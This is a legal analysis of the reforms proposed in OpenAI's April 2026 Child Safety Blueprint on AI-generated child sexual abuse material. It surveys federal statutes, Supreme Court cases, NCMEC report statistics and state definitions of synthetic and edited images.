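# Legal reforms proposed in OpenAI's April 2026 Child Safety Blueprint

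## The blueprint and the legal terms it uses

The Child Safety Blueprint is a policy paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about the sexual exploitation of children with generative AI (software that produces images, video, audio or text on request). The eleven-page paper, whose full title is *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), gives its date only as April 2026; Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) gives the exact date, April 8. The paper asks US states to change their criminal law by naming AI-generated and edited pictures in their statutes on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), making clear that trying to create such material is a crime even when an AI system refuses, and protecting companies that detect, report and test in good faith. It also asks for federal law to match.

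### Who contributed

*Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, the announcement that accompanied OpenAI's paper, credits feedback from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), Thorn, the Attorney General Alliance, and two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. NCMEC is the nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. Thorn is a nonprofit that builds software for detecting CSAM. In April 2024, it enlisted OpenAI in a set of commitments on safer product design (OpenAI, 2024).

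Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes the Alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit forum where attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, work together on policy and enforcement. On November 13, 2025, Jackson, a Democrat, and Brown, a Republican, launched an AI task force with the Alliance, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined at the start. The group's job is to spot emerging problems, develop basic safeguards for AI developers and keep a standing forum going, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). Jackson and Brown chair it, and OpenAI is an industry co-chair. Their welcome of the blueprint is therefore not an outside review, since they lead a task force alongside the company that wrote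 it, but that is no reason to dismiss their views.

None of the forewords mentions attempt liability, a safe harbor or any other change to criminal law. Jackson and Brown praise layered technical defenses and add that a voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments. Karen White, the Alliance's executive director, commends the paper in general terms. Michelle DeLaune, NCMEC's president, is encouraged that companies are thinking about designing their tools more responsibly, but her foreword doesn't show that NCMEC supports any particular bill.

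### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI divides the blueprint into three priority areas and asks for legislation only in the first. The second and third are labeled "Best Practices", and the blueprint proposes no law that would require companies to follow them. In the second, OpenAI advises companies reporting to NCMEC to say who did what, where and when, include enough of a chat for an investigator to understand it, and bundle related files into one report. In the third, it says AI systems should detect and refuse abusive requests, and people should review the serious cases.

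The legislative area has four parts, in this order:

1. **Definitions.** States should explicitly prohibit AI-generated CSAM and "digitally altered/computer-edited" CSAM, covering knowing and intentional possession, production and distribution. OpenAI wants definitions that do not demand "unrealistic proof standards", a phrase it leaves unexplained.
2. **Attempts.** State law should clearly reach attempts to produce, solicit, upload, distribute or traffic CSAM, including attempts that involve synthetic generation. Attempt liability is criminal responsibility for trying to commit a crime without completing it. Many attempt laws require a substantial step, meaning conduct beyond mere preparation, as well as intent. OpenAI does not say whether typing a prompt should count as one.
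3. **Safe harbor.** A safe harbor is a rule that shields specified conduct from liability if stated conditions are met. OpenAI wants one for good-faith efforts to detect exploitation, report it, preserve evidence, develop protective technology and do safety research. The research includes red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce prohibited output in order to fix the weakness. Negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct would stay outside.
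4. **Federal alignment.** Federal policymakers should support matching proposals on reporting, evidence and accountability, reduce gaps between jurisdictions, and give clear protection to good-faith red teaming with images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice.

The blueprint lists topics for a bill but supplies no statutory text, which leaves large choices open. For example, a state could write the safe harbor as a flat exemption or as an affirmative defense, which a defendant must raise and usually prove to avoid conviction. The difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to let its staff run a test.

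### Synthetic images, edited images and the law

Child-protection groups and many governments now use the term CSAM for what older statutes call child pornography. The Department of Justice, victims' organizations and many states prefer it because it describes the abuse more accurately, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a North Dakota Legislative Council memo for state legislators. Federal statutes still use "child pornography."

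A fully synthetic image is AI-generated and depicts no actual, identifiable child. An edited image begins as a picture of a real child, which somebody alters, with AI or older software, into a sexual depiction. Courts often call edited images "morphed".

OpenAI's terms "AI-generated" and "digitally altered" do not match the legal categories neatly, because they classify pictures by how they were made, while the legal categories depend heavily on who is in them. An AI system can produce an entirely new picture that shows a real classmate's face. That picture is AI-generated, but it legally belongs with the edited images because it shows an identifiable minor, meaning a real person under 18 whom a viewer can recognize, for example by the face.

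Recognition matters because the First Amendment binds state legislatures as well as Congress. The Supreme Court has left certain categories of expression unprotected, including child pornography and obscenity. It excluded child pornography in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because making and selling it harms children. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct, as the applicable law defines it, in a patently offensive way. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

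A prosecutor with a picture of a real child's abuse does not have to prove any of that, but one with a fully synthetic picture generally has to use obscenity law. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article by Olivia D'Andrea published by the National Association of Attorneys General (a different body from the Alliance), describes the same division in federal law, with fully synthetic images falling under the obscenity statute and images of identifiable children under the child pornography statutes.

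### Who prosecutes and who investigates

State and federal criminal law overlap almost completely in this field, so a person can violate both with a single collection of files. The Constitution's bar on double jeopardy does not stop both governments from bringing charges, because the Supreme Court treats them as separate sovereigns.

In North Dakota, knowingly possessing child pornography is a Class C felony, and the North Dakota Legislative Council lists circumstances that raise it to Class B, such as possessing twenty or more images. In 2025 the legislature extended the offense to computer-generated images of minors. Federal possession law already applied in the state and still does, but the change let state prosecutors bring such cases in state court without waiting for a federal prosecutor to take them. Most of the blueprint's legislative requests concern this kind of gap, where conduct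 may already be a federal crime but a local prosecutor lacks a clear state charge.

State and federal investigations also overlap. The Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, which bring together state and local police, do much of the work. The main federal agencies are the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Their cases often begin with a report from NCMEC.

### NCMEC and the CyberTipline

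NCMEC is a private organization with a central role under federal law. Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* that it grew out of the 1981 abduction and murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh in Florida. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, a reporting system open to the public and to providers, the companies that run online services or AI systems. Federal law requires US providers to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them on their services.

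NCMEC staff review reported files, label them by content and estimated age, and estimate where the offense happened. They then make each report available to the police force best placed to act. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year. Providers sent all but about 170,000 of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. Most reports involved users outside the United States. About 1.9 million were linked to a particular US state, and these are the most likely to reach the prosecutors who apply the statutes OpenAI wants to change.

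A report is a tip that may concern one file or many, duplicate another report, or turn out to involve no crime. This matters when interpreting the AI figures, which people have badly misread.

### How many reports involve AI

The North Dakota Legislative Council says NCMEC received 1.5 million tips related to AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. D'Andrea's article for the National Association of Attorneys General puts the 2025 total at 400,000 reports, of which more than 182,000 were "actionable". Both sets of numbers come from NCMEC, and reports from one company account for the difference between the totals.

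NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses to report what it finds when scanning data for AI projects. Amazon was checking public web data for known CSAM before using that data to train its models, so these reports were about potential training data rather than the output of an AI system.

Most of these reports were not about CSAM either. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon about its reporting on April 8. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later that it had made 1,098,047 reports, of which human reviewers confirmed 4,376. It retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. By August, Amazon had people confirming such matches before it reported them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child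 Safety Results* (2026).

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the first release of the year's figures, the organization sorted them by what the user or company had done:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, without Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
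| Users attempting to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |

These rows add up to about 330,000, about 70,000 short of the expected remainder. The first version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page repeated this breakdown. In a later version, NCMEC raised the last row to more than 200,000, which closes the gap. It also gave the total as "more than 400,000" and removed the mention of Amazon. By November 2026, the lower total was the one being cited, for example in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

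The 182,000 figure is almost certainly the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. NCMEC describes these as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM, but does not call them actionable. It says the Amazon reports lacked actionable information, and D'Andrea seems to have inferred that the others had it. Some reports from AI companies clearly did not. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC at first found more than 90% of the reports from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, unusable because they contained so little information about the user. X.AI later resubmitted them with more detail.

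Four fifths of the 182,000 reports are in the row for files that were already CSAM. Someone who uploads such a file to an AI service possesses illegal material whatever the system does next, so any state can charge that person without a new definition. The rows closest to OpenAI's first two proposals, generating or possessing AI-made material and attempting to generate it, total about 37,000 reports, roughly a fortieth of the number that North Dakota's legislators read. That is still a lot, and an unknown share of the unclear reports may belong in those rows too.

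The size of the increase is also uncertain. Going from 67,000 reports to 1.5 million in a year would be a 22-fold rise, and going to 400,000 would be a sixfold one. Even the sixfold figure is shaky, because the 2024 base may also include Amazon reports. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year.

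Pfefferkorn attributes much of the confusion to the reporting form's single checkbox for "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI-made images, text prompts, uploads of old material and material found in training data. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies label material as confirmed AI, suspected AI or unknown. This would help investigators decide whether they are looking for a real child. It would not fix the problem Pfefferkorn describes, because the labels don't show what part AI played and there is no label for material known to be real.

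NCMEC's counts of files and victims are smaller and more reliable. NCMEC says its staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. It also counts more than 275 identified victims of such material in 2024 and 2025, many of them victimized by people who already had direct access to them. None of these published totals separates fully synthetic images from pictures of identifiable children, so they don't show how many cases depend on the kind of image that is hardest to prosecute under existing law.

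## What federal law already prohibits

Federal law has two sets of offenses for sexual pictures of children, because the Supreme Court has accepted two reasons for denying such pictures First Amendment protection. The child pornography statutes are based on harm to a real child, while the obscenity statute is based on the content of the picture and applies whether or not the child exists. An AI-generated picture may violate both, only the obscenity statute, or neither.

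### From *Ferber* to the PROTECT Act

In 1977, Congress made it a crime to use a child under 16 to produce sexual pictures, but it initially banned distributing them only when they were obscene and the distributor was acting for commercial gain, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

New York and nineteen other states went further and banned distribution whether or not the material was obscene. New York's law reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) after Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookstore, sold two films to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted Ferber of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under the law that had no obscenity requirement. The Court therefore had to decide whether a state can punish someone for selling a sexual film of children that a jury does not find obscene.

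The justices said yes, and Justice Byron White explained for the majority why *Miller* was the wrong test. Whether an average person finds a film prurient has no bearing on whether making it hurt a child, and a work with serious artistic value can still record abuse. The pictures are a permanent record, circulating them adds to the harm, and selling them gives people a reason to produce more. White thought they had almost no expressive value.

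White also set a limit that still governs AI-generated pictures. The First Amendment protects a depiction that is not obscene and does not reproduce a live performance. He suggested that a filmmaker who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

Two years later, Congress dropped the obscenity and commercial requirements from federal law and raised the age of protection to 18, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council. After personal computers arrived, the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the definition of child pornography to sexually explicit pictures of anyone who "appears to be" a minor, whether or not a child took part (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2003). The act also covered material promoted in a way that conveyed the impression that it showed a minor and, separately, edited pictures of identifiable minors.

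The Free Speech Coalition, an adult-entertainment trade association, challenged the language on appearance and promotion. *The Supreme Court Strikes Down a “Virtual” Child Porn Law* (Aronson, 2002) notes that it did not challenge the ban on edited pictures. On April 16, 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both challenged provisions by a 6–3 vote in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), with Justice Anthony Kennedy writing the opinion. According to the Federalist Society's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* summary, the provisions did not fit *Miller* because a prosecutor did not have to show that a picture offended community standards. They did not fit *Ferber* either, because a picture made without a child records no crime and has no victim. Kennedy also observed that teenage sexuality and the abuse of children are old literary themes, and gave *Romeo and Juliet* as an example.

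The government had argued that abusers might use virtual pictures to seduce children, and that convincing fakes would make it harder to prosecute people for pictures of real children. The Court answered that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, and that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Prosecutors make much the same arguments about generative AI today, so this part of the ruling is the main obstacle to a simple federal ban on realistic synthetic images.

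Congress responded on April 30, 2003, with the PROTECT Act. The Act replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and narrowed the range of conduct that counts as sexually explicit in such pictures. It also rewrote the defense for people whose pictures involved no real child, created an obscenity offense for depictions of minors, and turned the promotion provision into a pandering offense, which covers offering or requesting material as child pornography.

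The Supreme Court has reviewed part of the PROTECT Act. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), it upheld the pandering offense because the crime is offering or seeking material that the person presents as real child pornography, whatever the file actually contains. North Dakota's legislative memo overstates the ruling by reporting that the Court upheld the Act. *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM*, a report from the child-protection think tank CHILD USA, correctly notes that the justices did not address the Act's new definition.

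### The child pornography track

The definition is in section 2256(8) of Title 18, the federal criminal code. It covers any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct, including stored data that a computer can convert into an image, if the depiction fits one of three limbs in the U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*:

- Limb (A), real minors: somebody used an actual minor engaging in the conduct to produce the picture.
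- Limb (B), indistinguishable images: the picture is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor. The test is whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count as indistinguishable.
- Limb (C), identifiable minors: somebody created, adapted or modified the picture so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

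Under limb (C), a viewer may recognize the child by face, likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, and prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is. The definition also protects adults whose childhood photographs someone has used. Limb (C) covers new AI images of real children, as well as altered photographs, because it includes pictures that somebody "created".

"Sexually explicit conduct" means actual or simulated sexual acts and the lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Nudity alone does not meet this definition, so images made by "nudify" apps, which remove clothing from people in photographs, may or may not qualify.

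Under *§ 2252A* of the U.S. Code, a first offender who knowingly transports, receives, distributes or sells child pornography, or copies it for distribution, faces 5 to 20 years in prison. Possessing it, or accessing it with intent to view, carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the picture involves a prepubescent child or one under 12. Earlier convictions for related crimes raise the penalty to 10 to 20 years for possession or access, and to 15 to 40 years for the other offenses. Attempts carry the same penalties.

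In 2008 Congress added an offense for edited images. Anyone who distributes an "adapted or modified" depiction of an identifiable minor, or produces one intending to distribute it, faces up to 15 years in prison with no minimum. The general distribution offense covers the same images and has a five-year minimum, so prosecutors can choose between the two charges. But the 2008 wording omits "created", so an image that an AI system generated from scratch may fit the general offense better.

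Under section 2252A(c), a defendant can defeat most of these charges by proving either that everyone engaging in the conduct was a real adult or that no actual minor was used in production. The defendant must give notice of the defense at least 14 days before trial. Congress excluded cases under limb (C) from the second defense, so someone who put a real child's face into a picture cannot use it.

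Under limb (B), a photorealistic synthetic image is child pornography, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that the child is real. But under the defense, a defendant has a complete answer to a charge of possession or distribution if they can show that an AI system made the image, for example with saved prompts and generation files. In practice, limb (B) therefore works less as a ban on synthetic images than as a rule that makes the defendant prove the child is not real. It helps the government most when the image may well show a real child whom nobody has found. In 2003, Congress had already written a solution to this proof problem, which people now raise about AI.

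It is still uncertain how the defense applies to generative AI. Developers train image models on enormous numbers of photographs, many of them of children, which raises the question of whether the models' output is produced using an actual minor. The natural reading of that phrase is narrower, but the statute predates the technology and does not settle the question. The National Association of Attorneys General article also leaves open whether training could make a generated child "existing" and identifiable.

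Two offenses in section 2252A cover synthetic images and don't allow this defense. One is pandering, which includes advertising an AI-generated file as real child pornography. The other is giving a minor a picture that is, or appears to be, of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, in order to persuade the recipient to do something illegal. Both carry 5 to 20 years in prison.

### The obscenity track

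The U.S. Code's *§ 1466A. Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers a visual depiction "of any kind", expressly including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Under subsection (c), the minor depicted does not have to exist, whereas child pornography law depends on whether the minor is real.

Prosecutors can use either of two content tests. Under the full obscenity test, the image must show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and must meet all three parts of *Miller*. Under the alternative, it must show what is or appears to be a minor in one of several listed graphic acts, and must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which is the only part of *Miller* this test keeps. The alternative requires less proof at trial, but it is more open to challenge on appeal because it reuses the "appears to be" wording that the Court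 rejected in 2002. The full obscenity test is therefore the safer basis for a case about a fully synthetic image.

Section 1466A uses the penalties in section 2252A. Producing, distributing or receiving such a picture, or possessing it with intent to distribute, carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Simple possession carries up to 10 years, but the right to keep obscene material at home may limit that charge. Whether that right covers AI-generated images is at issue in *United States v. Anderegg*. The maximum for possession rises to 20 years for pictures of younger children, but that provision refers to an "image of child pornography", and it is unclear whether it applies when the child is fictional.

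Each case under the full obscenity test needs its own judgment about the particular work and the community's standards. CHILD USA concludes that legislators therefore cannot use obscenity law to ban AI-generated images as a category. That is right, though it is hard to estimate how much this limit matters in practice. A jury would probably have little trouble finding a realistic picture of a child's abuse patently offensive. The test would matter more for milder pictures and for drawn works with some claim to artistic merit.

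### Edited images of real children

*Free Speech Coalition* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects edited images. The Court remarked only that such images affect real children, which makes them more like the pictures in *Ferber*. Lower courts have had to decide whether that similarity is enough to leave the images unprotected. Their cases usually involve a child's face placed on an adult's body, so the picture shows a real child who was not abused to make it.

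Most courts have let the government prosecute such cases. In *United States v. Hotaling*, the defendant had put the faces of real girls on adult bodies. The trial court relied in 2008 on the psychological harm that *Ferber* had recognized, including the harm to a victim of knowing that the pictures are still circulating. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit agreed in 2011 that the First Amendment did not protect the images.

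The Sixth Circuit took the same view in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), where the defendant was far more sympathetic. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, edited stock photographs of two girls into sexual pictures. He used them as defense exhibits in child pornography cases, to show how hard it is to tell a real picture from a fake. The girls sued under the federal civil remedies, and the court upheld an award of $300,000. It held that the pictures harmed identifiable children, had little expressive value and raised none of the Supreme Court's concerns about literature. Boland was liable despite his purpose, so good intentions may not protect a researcher either.

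The Eighth Circuit disagreed on the constitutional question in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for videos of animal cruelty and described child pornography as a special case because its market is closely tied to the underlying abuse. An edited picture made from an adult's body records no abuse, so the Eighth Circuit treated it as protected speech. It still upheld the distribution conviction because it found that the law survived strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

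In *United States v. Mecham*, Costa (2020), writing for the Fifth Circuit, gives the fullest answer to *Anderson*. The defendant had put the faces of his four granddaughters into more than 30,000 pornographic files, some of which a computer repair technician found. The court held that a passing discussion in a case about animal videos could not overrule decades of decisions based on reputational and emotional harm to children. It affirmed the conviction but sent the 97-month sentence back because the trial judge had applied an increase for sadistic images even though no child had taken part in a sex act.

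Costa's reading is more persuasive, since *Stevens* never mentions reputational harm. Still, a prosecutor in the Eighth Circuit may have to defend each application of the law under strict scrutiny. Possession is harder to defend than distribution because a picture that nobody else sees does less harm to a child's reputation. The North Dakota memo describes the courts as consistent on edited images and omits *Anderson*, although North Dakota is in the Eighth Circuit.

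### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act adds

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images of real people without their consent. It creates seven offenses covering authentic images, "digital forgeries" and threats to publish either. A digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual made or altered with AI or other technology.

When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it. When the victim is a minor, they must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The North Dakota Legislative Council describes this as a lower burden of proof, but the difference is in the elements of the offense, which prosecutors must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Publishing a minor's image carries up to three years in prison.

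That is far below the penalties in section 2252A, so the act matters most for pictures that the child pornography definition does not cover. A fake nude of a classmate may show no sexually explicit conduct and still count as an intimate image. The act also gives victims a remedy that does not depend on a prosecutor. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host user content have had to run a process for removing images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

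The act does not make it a crime to create or possess a forgery. It also does not cover fully synthetic images, because without an identifiable person there is no offense and no one to request removal.

### Three pictures under the same law

Suppose an adult with no criminal record makes a sexually explicit picture, emails it to someone and keeps a copy on a laptop. Whatever kind of picture it is, prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and that there was a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which use of the internet normally establishes. What else they must prove depends on the picture.

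| Picture | Best statute | What prosecutors must prove about it | Prison range for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph of a real child | Section 2252A, using limb (C) of section 2256(8) | It appears to show an identifiable minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct | Distribution: 5–20 years, or up to 15 under the edited-image offense. Possession: up to 10, or 20 if the child is under 12 |
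| Photorealistic fully synthetic image | Section 1466A | It depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene | Production or distribution: 5–20 years. Possession: up to 10 |
| Cartoon of a fictional child | Section 1466A | The same as for the photorealistic image | The same as for the photorealistic image |

The edited photograph is the easiest case to prosecute. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the image is obscene, who the child is by name, or that the child was physically abused, and the defendant cannot argue in defense that no real minor was used to make it.

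For the photorealistic image, a prosecutor could begin with a charge under section 2252A and limb (B), and might well do so before investigators know whether the child is real. If the defendant then proves that the picture is synthetic, that charge fails, leaving obscenity. The pandering offense would also apply if the email had described the picture as real.

A cartoon can never fall under limb (B), because the definition of "indistinguishable" excludes cartoons. But if a jury finds it obscene, emailing it carries the same five-year minimum prison sentence as emailing a photograph of a real child's abuse.

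### What federal law still leaves out

OpenAI argues for reform partly on the grounds that existing statutes are outdated. The National Association of Attorneys General article goes further and says the lawmakers who wrote them could not have fathomed the present problem. This is mostly wrong as a description of federal law. Congress has explicitly included computer-generated pictures in the definition of child pornography since 1996, and prosecutors have used the existing statutes against AI users. CHILD USA cites a North Carolina child psychiatrist who was sentenced to 40 years in prison in 2023 for crimes that included using a web-based AI application to turn pictures of clothed minors into child pornography, although the sentence also covered the sexual exploitation of a minor.

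The largest gap comes from the Constitution. A realistic synthetic image is generally lawful if it shows no identifiable child and is not obscene, and neither Congress nor a state can change that by adding "AI-generated" to a definition.

Congress has the power to close other gaps. Unlike child pornography offenses, section 1466A offenses do not carry sex offender registration, a presumption of detention before trial or mandatory supervised release, and they are not exempt from the statute of limitations. The pending ENFORCE Act would change this. Victims also have weaker remedies under obscenity law. They can sue for actual damages under section 2252A(f), but section 2255, which guarantees $150,000 without proof of the amount lost, does not cover section 1466A. This difference matters only when an obscenity case involves a recognizable child, since a fictional child has no losses to recover.

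Federal law also has no exception for testing, so a safety researcher who deliberately gets a model to produce prohibited images could be liable under either track. There is a defense for people who possess fewer than three images, show them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroy or report them. But it covers only possession, not producing an obscene image, and a test large enough to be useful would quickly exceed the limit.

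## The proposal to write AI-generated images into state law

The blueprint's first proposal would give local prosecutors a clear state charge for AI-generated and edited CSAM. OpenAI wants states to explicitly ban "knowing and intentional possession, production, and distribution" of both, consistent with their existing laws and regardless of the technology used. It also wants definitions that are "durable and technologically workable" and avoid "unrealistic proof standards".

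The blueprint uses the phrase "knowing and intentional," but the federal statute and North Dakota's possession offense require only that the person acted knowingly. A state that copied the phrase word for word could require prosecutors to prove more about intent for AI images than for photographs. OpenAI probably does not intend this, since it also asks for consistency with existing law.

The phrase "unrealistic proof standards" is vaguer. It most plausibly means having to prove that the child in the picture exists. It could also mean having to prove who the child is, or that a computer made the picture. A legislature would need different wording to remove each burden.

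### Where older statutes fail

A typical older statute punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a picture of a minor engaging in sexual conduct, and it defines a minor as a person under 18. A fully synthetic image falls outside that wording because it shows no real person. An edited image of a real child may also fall outside it, because the child never engaged in the conduct and the body shown may be an adult's or synthetic.

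A legislature only has to extend its existing law to pictures altered so that a real child appears to take part in sexual conduct if it wants to cover edited images. A law that also covers synthetic images has to drop the requirement of a real child, which makes it much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

Maine had not made even the easier change when, in the summer of 2025, a man there used AI to turn photographs he had taken of children at a soccer game into sexually explicit images. Davis's *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (2026) reports that police knew who he was and what he was doing but could not charge him under Maine law. A federal charge may have been possible, because Congress wrote the federal identifiable-minor provision for pictures like these.

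Requiring proof of an actual child also makes it harder to prosecute cases in which the child is real. Suppose police find a photorealistic picture of abuse on a laptop and nobody recognizes the child. Under an older statute, the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the picture shows an actual minor. For decades the picture itself was more or less sufficient proof, because there was hardly any way to make one without a real child. Now the defense can suggest that software made it, and the prosecutor needs more evidence, such as an identified victim, a match with a file that investigators already know, or testimony from a forensic expert.

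Andrew Ritland, the county attorney in Mahaska County, Iowa, says prosecutors there increasingly find AI images mixed in with real ones, with "effectively no real way to tell between the two". This is the best argument for new definitions, because it holds even if a picture of a fictional child harms nobody. It is hard to know how many prosecutions have failed for this reason. Government lawyers warned the Supreme Court of this problem in *Free Speech Coalition*, when convincing fakes were rare, and the warning is far more credible today.

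### The wording states have chosen

Most states with AI laws in this area combine two elements, as D'Andrea explains in the article for the National Association of Attorneys General. The first is a test of how the image looks, which replaces proof that a child exists. The second is a phrase about how someone made the image, which shows courts that the legislature meant to cover computer-generated images.

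Laws in Alabama and Arkansas use the phrase "virtually indistinguishable". In Alabama, a picture meets that test if a reasonable person would conclude that it shows an actual individual under 18. Both states cover pictures "created, altered, or produced by digital, computer generated, or other means". The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Alabama's law to October 2024 and Arkansas's to July 2025.

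Because that phrase ends with "or other means," prosecutors would not have to prove that AI made a picture. A statute that covered only AI-made pictures would require that proof, which is the reverse of the old forensic problem.

**California** covers "digitally altered or artificial-intelligence-generated data" that depicts "what appears to be a person under 18". As D'Andrea notes, this standard is looser than Alabama's, because a viewer has to see a minor in the picture but doesn't have to believe that the minor is real. An obviously computer-made image could therefore qualify in California but not in Alabama. The state added this language to its existing statutes, so a prosecutor who can't tell whether a picture is a photograph may be able to rely on the old and new provisions in the alternative. However, the Supreme Court rejected the wording "appears to be" in 2002, at least for a law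 with no obscenity requirement.

**North Carolina** covers computer-generated depictions, including those made with AI, but only where a reasonable person would believe that the image shows an identifiable individual. D'Andrea considers this substantively similar to Alabama's test. That seems wrong, or at least hasty, because Alabama's test requires only that a viewer believe the image shows an actual child, and a viewer can believe that without knowing which child it is.

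The more natural reading of North Carolina's wording is that the individual must be someone a viewer could really recognize. Still, someone could argue that a lifelike invented face is covered because it might lead a viewer to believe that the child exists and could be identified. Other provisions of state law may also fit a synthetic image better. *Explicit Images*, WashU Law's guide to this legislation, lists the underlying bill as changing both the intimate-image and CSAM laws.

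North Dakota's House Bill 1386 of 2025 expanded the definition of "minor" in the chapter on sexual performances by children to include a computer-generated visual representation of a minor, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council. The new definition applies to every offense in the chapter that uses the word, which avoids amending each one separately but produces some odd results. For example, the chapter makes it a Class A felony to employ a minor in a sexual performance, or for a minor's parent to consent to one, but a computer-generated image cannot be employed and has no parent.

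The Council's account of the bill mentions no requirement that the image look real, so a cartoon drawn on a computer may count. It also mentions no obscenity test for possession. That makes possession the part of the law most open to challenge, because a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects keeping fully synthetic images at home (Jankowicz, *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, 2026).

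Other states differ on the same point. Arizona's HB 2678 applies when an AI-generated picture depicts an actual minor, while Texas's SB 20 applies whether or not it does. WashU Law warns that broader laws like Texas's may conflict with *Free Speech Coalition*. Washington joined the broader group on June 11, 2026. Its SB 5105 covers fabricated sexual images of minors even when no real child exists and gives prosecutors ten years to bring charges, according to CHILD USA's *SOL Tracker Update* (2026).

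States began banning computer-generated child pornography before generative AI. D'Andrea notes that Missouri and Wyoming made it a crime in 2006 and 2007, and that Wyoming extended its ban in 2021 to pictures made without an actual child.

### Two pictures under four definitions

The table applies the wording above to three sexually explicit images. The first is a photorealistic image that somebody made from a text prompt and that resembles no real child. The other two are pictures into which somebody has put the face of a real 15-year-old, one convincingly and one so crudely that anybody can see the head doesn't belong to the body. The table leaves out the other elements of the offense that prosecutors would have to prove, such as knowledge and, where a state requires it, obscenity.

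| State wording | Synthetic image | Convincing edit | Crude edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama and Arkansas: "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California: "appears to be" under 18 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| North Carolina: an identifiable individual | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered if a viewer would recognize the child |
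| North Dakota: "minor" includes a computer-generated one | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

These definitions easily cover a convincing edit, and the Maine case involved something close to that. The police there could probably have brought a charge under any of the definitions.

Crudely edited images are a harder problem for states that rely on a realism test. A student whose face is on a badly made picture may suffer as much as one whose face is on a convincing one, because everybody at school knows who it is. A realism test has little to do with that harm because it was designed for pictures that might be photographs. A state that wants to protect recognizable children also needs an identifiable-minor provision. Alabama and Arkansas may have such a provision elsewhere in their codes, but the phrase "virtually indistinguishable" does not cover crude images of recognizable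 children.

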